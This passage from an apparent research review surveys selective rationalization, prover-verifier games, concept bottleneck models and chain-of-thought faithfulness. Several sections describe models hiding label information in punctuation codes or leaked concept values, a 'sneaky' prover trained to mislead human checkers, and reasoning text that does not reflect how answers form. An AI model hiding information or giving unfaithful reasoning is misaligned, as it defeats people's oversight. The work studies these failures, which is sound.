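The loss is 2 at π = 0, where the selector always picks B, rises to 7.3 at π = ⅔, and falls to 1 at π = 1, where it always picks A. A selector that starts by picking A 60% of the time will therefore drift to B, even though A has the lower loss. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is concave in this way whenever the predictor is the best one for the current selector, so training can get stuck at selections that are not the best.

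In interlocking, training misses a solution with a lower loss, whereas degeneration is a fault in the objective itself, because an empty explanation can have the lowest possible loss. Two experiments deliberately set up these failures and show how differently they affect accuracy. In one, Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor only on each review's opening sentence, which was usually about appearance, then trained both networks to judge aroma. In the other, reported in *FR* (2022), Liu, Wang and colleagues first trained the selector to signal the label by whether it picked the first word, then trained both networks to judge palate. F1 measures overlap with the words people marked, from 0 to 100, and penalises both missing and extra words.

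| Starting point | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor after 10 passes on opening sentences | 82.6% | 61.5 |
| Predictor after 20 passes | 76.8% | 11.0 |
| Selector whose signal is right 63.1% of the time | 87.2% | 43.9 |
| Selector whose signal is right 75.5% of the time | 87.6% | 8.8 |

In the first experiment, accuracy fell along with the quality of the explanations. In the second, the explanations became almost worthless while accuracy ended slightly higher. The two failures can overlap, and the *FR* paper calls both "degeneration", but the first is the only one a developer might notice by watching accuracy.

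### Remedies and their assumptions

The 2019 paper's remedy is to test what the unselected words predict. A third network tries to infer the label from them, and the selector pays a penalty unless that network's loss exceeds the predictor's by a margin h:

penalty = max(0, predictor's loss − third network's loss + h)

A selector that picks only a full stop leaves all the evidence to the third network and is penalized. This approach assumes that the useful evidence fits within the length limit, but film reviews often repeat their verdict several times, so even a good selection can leave plenty behind. A selector can also meet the requirement while adding a signal to the evidence it picks.

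*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds a rival selector that picks evidence for the wrong class. For the positive class, the first selector picks words from positive reviews and the rival picks words from negative reviews. A discriminator is trained to tell their selections apart, while the first selector is trained to help it and the rival to fool it. Picking punctuation doesn't help the first selector, because the rival can find the same marks in negative reviews. But if "delicious" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the rival can match it only 5% of the time.

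Chang and colleagues conclude that their method will not degenerate, but their proof assumes that the words in a review are independent and unordered. Real selectors can use context, for example by picking "delicious" from "not delicious". The method also did badly on aroma, and they attribute this to annotated passages that mix praise and criticism.

*FR* makes the selector and predictor less separate by giving them a shared encoder to read text, so they differ only in their final layers. The predictor therefore benefits from what the selector learns about full reviews, and is less likely to adapt to whatever fragments it receives first. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that, at the optimum, the predictor gives the same output for every uninformative selection, which would make signalling impossible. But one step infers that two selections are the same because they lead to the same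 prediction, and different selections can lead to the same prediction. The experiments support the method better than the proof does. With the strongest signalling selector from the table above, the shared encoder raised F1 from 8.8 to 51.0.

Setting different learning rates for the selector and predictor controls how quickly the predictor adapts. In the same paper, explanations of aroma ratings were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) bases a method on this difference, assuming that the selector will learn to select real evidence if the predictor doesn't settle too early. That assumption is plausible for interlocking, but changing the learning rates doesn't change the loss of a perfect punctuation code.

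To counter interlocking, Yu and colleagues add a predictor that reads every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities. Because this predictor keeps learning from sentences the selector seldom picks, it can guide the selector back to them. A further term keeps the two predictors' outputs close, and only the original predictor remains after training. The method raised F1 from 11.0 to 46.3 in the aroma experiment with 20 passes. In the corresponding palate experiment, F1 was 0.6 with and without the method.

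The table shows F1 on ordinary beer reviews, first for the basic design and then for each remedy. The basic design's score for appearance ranges from 56.2 to 72.8 because the experiments used different settings, so only the change within each cell is informative.

| Remedy | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the unselected words | 72.8 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 66.7 | 51.0 → 50.3 |
| Rival selector | 56.2 → 59.9 | 57.3 → 40.1 | 47.5 → 50.9 |
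| Shared encoder | 72.3 → 82.8 | 58.1 → 73.4 | 65.5 → 67.0 |
| Predictor that reads every sentence | 72.8 → 72.9 | 65.9 → 70.0 | 51.0 → 58.0 |

The first row comes from Yu and colleagues' 2021 comparison. The 2019 paper reported better results for the same remedy, including an increase from 80.0% to 85.2% in the share of annotated words that the selector found. All these scores measure agreement with human annotators, which is only indirect evidence of how the predictor uses the words. Future comparisons will need other data because the beer reviews have been withdrawn at the website's request.

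### More capable selectors

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) describes a more basic objection by Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that any selector that can form a good internal representation of the label can cause degeneration. A selector needs some idea of the label to recognise evidence for it, and it can use that same idea to pass the label to the predictor in code.

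*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) collects results that fit this argument. With small recurrent networks and about 10% of the words selected, the basic design's F1 was 48.8 for appearance, 63.7 for aroma and 58.7 for palate. With BERT, a much larger pretrained language model, the scores were 20.0, 27.6 and 22.8. The BERT figures come from another team's experiments, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

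Storek and colleagues respond by replacing some of the less important selected words with random ones before the predictor sees them. This disrupts a code made of punctuation and improved explanations from BERT-based selectors. But the method bases importance on how common and widespread a word is, so a code that used rarer words, such as unusual colours, could survive.

### False patterns in clean data

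A selector can create a misleading correlation even when the original data contain none. A word can be independent of the label across all reviews but correlated with it among a particular selector's choices, as the two probabilities for the full stop show. The 2025 paper argues that this can begin by accident. If an untrained selector happens to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns the pattern, and training then rewards the selector for strengthening it.

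To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick about 10% of the words, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these arbitrary selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same selections, which suggests that they contained little real evidence. But the second predictor had never been trained on fragments, so its score may understate how much evidence there was. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit arbitrary selections, but the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so much of its accuracy may come from memorisation rather than from a pattern the selector introduced.

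In a more direct test, they trained an attacker to pick words from each review that would make the predictor choose the wrong label. The attacker succeeded very often against the basic design. Their remedy trains the predictor to give 50/50 odds for whatever the attacker picks, which cut the attacker's success rate to around 50%. At the 10% setting, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate.

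The remedy assumes that real evidence for a label is at least as common in texts with that label as in others. Suppose the selector picks "delicious" from 40% of positive reviews and the attacker picks it from 10% of negative ones. With equal numbers of each, the predictor's best estimate that the word means "positive" is

(0.4 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.5) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.9

The same calculation gives 0.75 for a full stop that both can pick every time. The signal still works, but real evidence now works better.

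### Provers and verifiers

The selector and predictor share an objective, and any code that gives the right label satisfies it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a pair whose objectives partly conflict. A prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a verifier, which then answers the question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", so their objectives conflict only when the correct answer is "no".

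In one experiment, the task was to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the location of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to check that location. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

Conflict alone doesn't guarantee a useful verifier. Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome also depends on who commits to a strategy first:

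| Order of commitment | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows the particular question before choosing a strategy | The verifier adopts a rule that just gives the right answer and ignores the prover |
| The prover commits first | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Both commit at once, before the question | The verifier ignores the prover |
| The verifier commits first, before the question | None |

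The second row follows from the prover's loss, −log P(verifier says yes). Suppose half the answers are yes. If the prover's messages let the verifier be 99% confident of the right answer, the prover's average loss is

½ · (−log 0.99) + ½ · (−log 0.01) ≈ 2.31

If the messages reveal nothing and the verifier can't judge the question without them, it gives even odds, and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The prover therefore does better by revealing nothing.

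In the third row, a working arrangement and a useless one are both stable. The useless one is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither part can gain by changing its strategy alone, and it sustains itself much as the collapse of Capone's speaker and executor did. The payoff table for interlocking has the same structure.

If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule such as answering yes only if it finds a plus sign at the location the prover sends. The prover's best response is to send the correct location whenever there is one. This gives the verifier perfect accuracy, so ignoring the prover is no longer its best choice. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses a strategy knowing that a follower will respond optimally. The proof assumes that a reliable way of checking exists and that the players find their best strategies, which gradient training doesn't guarantee.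 A predictor that learns more slowly than its selector is loosely similar to a leader, but the two share an objective, so they can still develop a code.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. They rewarded the prover for convincing correct solutions when it was told to be helpful, and for convincing incorrect ones when it was told to be sneaky. In alternating rounds, they trained a smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As training progressed, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, so the training also made the prover better at misleading people.

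The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Their method needs problems with known answers, at least during training. They also distinguish a solution that people can check from an account of how the model found it. A prover could reach an answer one way and present a valid proof that works another way.

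Later theory mostly supports letting the verifier lead. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) proves that valid protocols correspond to approximate equilibria led by the verifier. This also holds for a version with two provers, where the paper uses a correlated equilibrium so that the provers can coordinate their strategies. But the right leader depends on the rules of the game. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a prover that always gives correct answers can lead, because it wins however much computing power its opponent has.

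*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has a solver produce a solution and a translator rewrite it so that a verifier can check it. The paper proves that when the verifier leads, every equilibrium gives a reliable check and a translation faithful to the solver's solution. But if the solver is wrong, even the translator meant to be faithful is rewarded for getting the verifier to accept an incorrect answer.

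## Given a readable channel and an unreadable one, which does a model use?

A selector can pass on an answer in code partly because nobody has told it which features count as evidence. Concept bottleneck models restrict this freedom by fixing the vocabulary in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe networks that first predict a list of concepts chosen by people, then predict the answer from those concepts alone:

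x → c → y

For a knee X-ray x, the concepts c include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer y is the severity of arthritis. The training data must include labels for both the concepts and the answer. After training, a radiologist can read the predicted concepts and correct them. In simulations, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

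On X-rays, the bottleneck cost no accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 concepts such as wing colour, the cost depended on how Koh and colleagues trained the two halves:

| Training method | Error on bird species |
|---|---|
| Separately, with the final predictor learning from true concepts | 24.0% |
| In sequence, with the final predictor learning from predicted concepts | 24.3% |
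| Jointly | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without a bottleneck | 17.3% |

Joint training does better because the error in the answer can reshape the concept values, but those values may then drift from their labels. In one X-ray model trained with too little weight on concept accuracy, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error in its answers.

### Leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. The study used a deliberately incomplete list of eight concepts. For example, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", and no other concept distinguishes them. The true concepts divide the ten classes into only six groups, so the best possible accuracy from these concepts alone is 60%. A standard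 concept bottleneck model scored 91.2%.

Leakage occurs when concept values carry more information than their labels describe. This can happen because the values are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no. A network could give "tops" a value of 0.99 for T-shirts, 0.95 for pullovers and 0.90 for shirts. A person would read all three as "yes", but the final predictor can use the differences to distinguish the garments. Small differences in the values of irrelevant concepts can carry information too. As with the punctuation code in selective rationalization, a readable output contains a message that people don't see.

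Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as

leakage = max(0, accuracy − best accuracy from the true concepts)

which is 31.2 percentage points here. When they corrected the concepts, accuracy fell toward 60%, because the corrections erased the hidden differences. One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the final predictor receives it. Another is to let each class depend only on the concepts that people have linked to it, which brought accuracy down to about 57% and measured leakage to zero. The measure can miss smaller leaks, however. A model that would score 50% without leakage and 57% with it also has a measured leakage of zero.

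Some researchers argue that leakage can be useful. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a distinction between harmful leakage and a benign kind that keeps extra information about the task while corrections to the concepts still work. Even with benign leakage, a reader can't tell everything a concept value contains.

A more open solution is to add a side channel, an unlabelled pathway beside the concepts. A FashionMNIST model from Kalampalikis and colleagues scored 92% with one. Koh and colleagues had already suggested side channels for incomplete concept lists, but warned that they make it impossible to correct one concept cleanly. If a user changes "bone spur" from yes to no, the side channel may still carry the network's original prediction about the spur.

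### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe many such designs with one formula:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z)

The sum runs over all possible concept values c and side-channel values z. The first factor predicts the concepts from the input, the second produces the side channel's output, and the third predicts the answer from both. This is the default mode. In bottleneck mode, a distribution that is the same for every input replaces p(z|x):

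p̄(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z) · p(y|c, z)

The answer can now depend on the input only through the concepts. The replacement p(z) can be an average over the training data or a learned value.

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the percentage of inputs for which both modes give the same answer. In effect, it applies the replacement test for a trivial role to the side channel. A score near 100% means the side channel's specific content hardly affects the answers.

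Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how far a measured score may be from the score on all possible inputs. For n test cases and a margin ε,

P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

They say that a score of 60% on 1,000 cases has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a wider one:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

The interval is therefore about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points would require about 4,600 cases.

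The score also needs a baseline, because two unrelated yes-or-no predictors that each answer "yes" 80% of the time agree on 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 68% of cases. A score of 68% could mean that the two modes have nothing in common except how often they answer "yes". The SIS does not detect changes that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in confidence from 95% to 55%.

### Unnecessary side channels

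Debot and Marra tested several designs on two image datasets. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive from concepts such as blond hair, which are not sufficient to do so. In MNIST-Addition, the input is two handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. The concepts identify each digit, so they determine the answer.

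Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both collections. On MNIST-Addition, some of these models relied heavily on the side channel even though their final predictors were flexible enough to learn addition from the concepts. An incomplete concept list therefore can't be the only reason models use side channels.

An ordinary training loss does not reward a model for using the readable channel. In these experiments, errors in the answer trained the side channel but not the concept predictor, so of the two, only the side channel could adapt directly to the task. By the shared-error argument, once the side channel had reduced the error, the final predictor had little left to learn from the concepts. The true concepts were sufficient for the task, but the side channel could still help when the predicted concepts were wrong. That benefit must have been small, because models penalized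 for using the side channel also reached high accuracy on this task.

Some of the difference in scores between models trained with and without the penalty may come from how the side channel's output was replaced. For side channels made of continuous numbers, Debot and Marra replaced the output with its average in models trained without the penalty, but with a learned constant in models trained with it. Li and Janson's experiments on GPT-2 showed that using an average can do much more damage than using a well-chosen constant.

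### The exclusive-or problem

A final predictor can also need the side channel because it is too simple. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, a relation called exclusive or. A linear predictor computes

s(c₁, c₂) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b

and answers "yes" if s is positive. Whatever the weights,

s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The task requires both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, so no linear predictor can solve it, even with perfect concepts.

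The side channel can solve it by computing the combinations itself. Let z₁ be 1 only when the first concept is present without the second, and z₂ be 1 only in the reverse case. The rule

s = z₁ + z₂ − ½

is always right, and it gives both readable concepts a weight of zero. If the four combinations are equally common, z₁ and z₂ each average ¼. Replacing them with these averages makes s zero for every input, so the predictor gives the same answer each time and agrees with the default mode in two cases out of four. The SIS is 50%, although the readable concepts contribute nothing.

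Debot and Marra use such cases to criticise the completeness score, an older measure by Havasi and colleagues. The score is the information about the answer in the concepts, divided by the information about it in the concepts and input together. Here the score is a perfect 1, because the concepts determine the answer. This shows that the side channel doesn't need to add information, but not whether the system gets that information from the readable concepts.

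A model can bypass its concepts even when the rules it applies to them are readable. In one design, the side channel produces a logical rule for each input, and the final predictor applies that rule to the concepts. If all five concepts are present, the rule "yes if all five are present" gives the same answer as "always yes". A person can read either rule but can't see why the network produced it, and with "always yes" the concepts don't affect the answer.

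### A penalty and its price

To reduce reliance on the side channel, Debot and Marra add the difference between the two modes to the loss:

loss = answer loss + α · concept loss + β · D(default prediction, bottleneck prediction)

D can be a symmetric form of the KL divergence, and a larger β pushes the two modes closer together. On MNIST-Addition, models with flexible predictors then reached high accuracy with almost no dependence on the side channel. Models with linear predictors could be accurate or rely on the concepts, but not both. A model based on logical rules also failed at first, but it achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence from the side channel once the researchers supplied rules learned by a decision tree, so the original rule learner had caused the failure.

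On CelebA, the best model with a linear predictor scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also moved the largest weights in the predictor for "young" from unlabelled side-channel values to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy fell by only 0.19 points, but the comparison used the most accurate model from each group, and the penalty may have been weak in the model that had it, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose at a very high SIS.

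With an incomplete concept list, some cost is unavoidable. Every answer that is right in default mode and wrong in bottleneck mode counts against the SIS, so

SIS ≤ 1 − (default accuracy − bottleneck accuracy)

In the FashionMNIST example, a model that scores 92% with its side channel can score at most 60% from the concepts if there is no leakage. Its SIS therefore can't exceed 68%.

### Dropping the side channel during training

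Kalampalikis and colleagues treat the side channel as modality dropout treats an input, switching all of it off with probability p during training. This makes a switched-off channel familiar to the final predictor, which avoids a common problem with removal tests. They measure reliance with Concept Channel Importance (CCI):

CCI = credit for concepts / (credit for concepts + credit for side channel)

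The credits are a form of Shapley value based on how much each channel improves the predictions. The researchers recommend a CCI above 0.5 and found that p = 0.8 usually worked well.

On FashionMNIST, the side channel mainly filled gaps in the concept list. Its outputs varied considerably for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts couldn't separate from similar items, but stayed almost constant for trousers and dresses. On bird photographs, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed up to 55% of the concepts. At p = 0.8, the CCI stayed above 0.5 even when only about 10% of the concepts remained, but at p = 0.1 it fell below 0.5 once about 40% had been removed.

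The CCI and SIS can differ. If either channel alone is enough to produce the answer, the two receive equal credit and the CCI is 0.5. The SIS is 100%, because the answers stay the same when the side channel is held constant. The CCI is therefore better for describing how the channels share credit, and the SIS is better for checking whether the concepts are enough for the finished model.

Debot and Marra compared dropout with their own penalty on CelebA, using a neural network as the final predictor. Dropout raised the SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, while the penalty could raise it further. This is unsurprising, since the penalty targets disagreement between the two modes. Dropout trains the model to answer correctly in both modes, so it does not suppress a side channel that improves those answers.

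### Updating the side channel after a correction

Marcou and colleagues accept that the side channel, which they call a residual, will affect the answer. Their aim is to keep it consistent with the concepts when a user makes a correction. They treat the scores for concepts and residual values as one joint Gaussian distribution. After a correction, the average residual score becomes

new μᵣ = μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ · Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ · (corrected concept scores − μ꜀)

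Here μᵣ and μ꜀ are the original means of the residual and concept scores, Σᵣ꜀ is the covariance between the two sets of scores, and Σ꜀꜀ is the covariance among the concept scores. Suppose there is one concept score with mean −1 and variance 1, and one residual score with mean 0. If their covariance is 0.8, correcting the concept score to 2 moves the residual's mean to 0.8 · 3 = 2.4. If their covariance is zero, the residual's mean stays at 0.

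They tested the method with shortened concept lists, 9 of 85 concepts for animals and 22 of 112 for birds:

| Model | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Similar model without a residual | 68.4% | 49.0% |
| With residual | 91.8% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary network | 92.5% | 64.8% |

An additional loss term trained the model to answer correctly after all its concepts had been corrected. The term mattered most when the residual was large. On the bird data, with 500 residual values and without this term, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy because the system had come to ignore them. With the term, corrections worked about equally well with 20 or 500 residual values, and correcting every concept raised accuracy above 90%.

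That figure probably overstates the benefit for a real user. In the bird data, all members of a species have the same concept labels, so a correction can reveal something about the species that isn't visible in the photograph. A strong response to corrections also doesn't show that the model relies little on its residual. Debot and Marra point out that a model can use its concepts heavily while its side channel still carries much of the information about the answer.

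### A language model with labelled concepts

A language model covers so many subjects that no concept list could be complete. Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, combines labelled concepts with two unlabelled routes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how an annotation system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects to tone. Just before the model predicts a token, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

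h = k + u + r

The known part k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts. The unknown part u is a similar sum over concepts that the model learned without labels, of which there are about three times as many. The residual r is whatever remains, so the split by itself blocks no information. The developers add loss terms and apply dropout to r to encourage the model to use k and u.

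The final layer is linear, so the score for a possible token y also splits exactly into three contributions, K, U and R. The concept contribution is

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)

averaged over predictions on held-out text. Guide Labs' own measurements put it at 0.876 for Steerling-8B. In smaller versions it generally rose with the amount of computation used in training. Madsen and colleagues conclude that larger models send more of their predictions through concepts.

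This share includes the unlabelled concepts, so it is not the share that a person can read. If K = 1, U = 6 and R = 1, the concept contribution is 0.875, but labelled concepts supply only an eighth of the total. In a test with about 1 billion parameters, storing the unlabelled concepts more compactly lowered the share from about 0.90 to 0.80. The capacity of the unlabelled concepts can therefore change the result even if the labelled list stays the same.

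The absolute values can mislead as well. If K = 5, U = −5 and R = 2, the concept contribution is 0.83, even though the known and unknown parts cancel and the token's whole net score comes from the residual. Unlike the SIS, this measure doesn't test whether the prediction would change if one part became constant.

It is also unclear whether the residual's share will keep shrinking. Madsen and colleagues fitted two curves to the concept contribution in the smaller models. The first used computation alone, approached 1, and predicted 0.915 for Steerling-8B. The second treated model size and the amount of training data separately and fitted better. It levelled off at 0.864 and predicted 0.844. The measured value lies between the two predictions.

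The developers considered removing the residual altogether, which would make the concept contribution 1 by construction. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters with and without it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the version with the residual scored about 0.36 and the version without it about 0.31. Guessing among the four options would score 0.25, so the advantage over guessing fell by nearly half. Without the residual, the loss on held-out text was also higher throughout training. The developers kept the residual because they didn't know how the gap in performance would change in a larger model.

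Steering gives some evidence about the labelled concepts themselves. After the main stage of training, but before a later stage that included practice with steering, Madsen and colleagues added the direction for a chosen concept to the model's internal state while it wrote. Another language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average over 72 concepts from 0.03 to 1.07, compared with 0.91 when the researchers described the concept in the prompt. But the text became less fluent, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, a problem the researchers link to less common concepts. These directions can influence what the model writes, but the test doesn't isolate the labelled route, because the altered state also feeds the unlabelled concepts and the residual.

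## Does a language model's answer depend on its intermediate reasoning?

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning text, before they answer. If x is the question, r the reasoning and y the answer, the process has two parts:

r = g(x)

y = f(x, r)

The question x reaches f directly as well as through the reasoning r. If f can answer correctly from x alone, it can earn a reward for correct answers without using r.

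The comparison with the systems in earlier sections is loose because g and f are the same network, rather than separate models for reasoning and output, so one can't stay untrained while the other learns. When the model answers, it can also draw on the internal activity it computed while writing r, which may contain more information than the text itself. The model writes r in steps, so a step can affect the answer by changing later steps, even if it has no direct effect.

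### Cutting and corrupting the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced two tests that much later work builds on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the corruption test, another model put a plausible mistake into one sentence, and the assistant continued reasoning from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owned at least four. The mistake changed 24% to 20%, so the assistant calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the assistant chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

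The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns summarise how often the answer changed across all the positions tested, where zero means it never changed.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of truncation | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
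| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Removing all of the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on the three sets of science questions. Answers can depend on the reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

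Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. Smaller models often depended on their reasoning more than larger ones, probably because a more capable model can answer more questions directly.

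### Answers that form early

If the model settles on an answer before it starts reasoning, its internal activity at that point should predict the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activity at the last position before the reasoning and computed

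w = average for questions later answered "yes" − average for questions later answered "no"

The more closely the model's activity on a new question aligned with the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes". The probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. Every model's score was at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social norms, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports. Scores were only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning also helped most, raising the largest model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

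Replacing a model's reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Replacing it with reasoning that implied the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms, the questions where reasoning contributed least to accuracy. The models usually gave the same answer without the text but often followed it when it implied a different one, so the text resembles the redundant smoke detectors more than an ignored message.

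Cox and colleagues also added a multiple of w to the model's internal activity while it wrote. This reversed answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. In one example, the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its new answer. Because they applied the change at every word, the experiment shows that w influences the answer but doesn't show that the answer was final before the reasoning began.

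Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways of predicting the final answer at each point in the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The methods were probing the model's internal activity, forcing the model to answer immediately, and having another language model read the reasoning so far. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, while the other language model caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three began with low accuracy and improved together.

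The researchers then stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer:

| Result | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning saved, DeepSeek-R1 | 67.7% | 33.4% |
| Reasoning saved, GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 26.1% |
| Share of original accuracy kept, DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 100.8% |
| Share of original accuracy kept, GPT-OSS-120B | 94.9% | 98.2% |

Removing the later part of the reasoning tests whether the answer depends on it. Most of the text was unnecessary on the easier questions, and a quarter to a third of it even on the harder ones. Phrases such as "Wait" or "Aha" were twice as common in answers with low probe confidence, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. However, individual phrases did not reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's prediction.

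In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the model's internal probability for the correct answer exceeded 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, with a range of 4.4% to 91.6% across combinations of model and test. In 58.0% of the about 168,000 detected mismatches, the internal probability barely changed as the text continued.

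Li and colleagues intervened on those steps to test whether they are useful, since timing alone doesn't show this. Replacing their text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing nearby or random steps lowered it more. Cutting off the reasoning at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This second result is less convincing, because steps after an answer has formed tend to come late, and a late cut preserves more of the reasoning. The internal measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it can miss cases where a model settles early on a wrong one.

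Timing agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. This seems to conflict with Goodfire's finding that the text follows the internal answer more closely on harder questions. But the result depends heavily on one planning test, ProsQA, and the rank correlation was not significant, so the conflict may not be real.

### Steps that do little

A chain of thought can include a few important steps among many that do little. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call steps with almost no effect on the answer decorative, and propose a True-Thinking Score to identify them. They slightly change the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately afterwards, and record the probability of the answer it gave after its full reasoning. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps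 changed too:

N = P(earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(earlier steps intact, step changed)

S = P(earlier steps changed, step intact) − P(earlier steps changed, step changed)

score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the step is necessary, and S measures whether it can lead to the answer when the other steps are unreliable. Suppose a step repeats an earlier calculation as a check. Changing it lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.94, because the original calculation is still there. But if the earlier steps are wrong, the check might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.60. The score is the average of N and S, ½ (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255, whereas N alone would make the check look useless.

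A later revision of the study applied the score to more recent models on the MATH set of mathematics problems. The share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The decorative steps were mostly intermediate calculations, and they appeared among high-scoring steps rather than only at the end. In a smaller model working on competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

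These figures may overstate how much of the reasoning is decorative. The model has to answer straight after the step being scored, and early in a long solution it may give the eventual answer almost no probability, whether the step is right or wrong. An early step can therefore score close to zero even if later work depends on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps scored higher on average.

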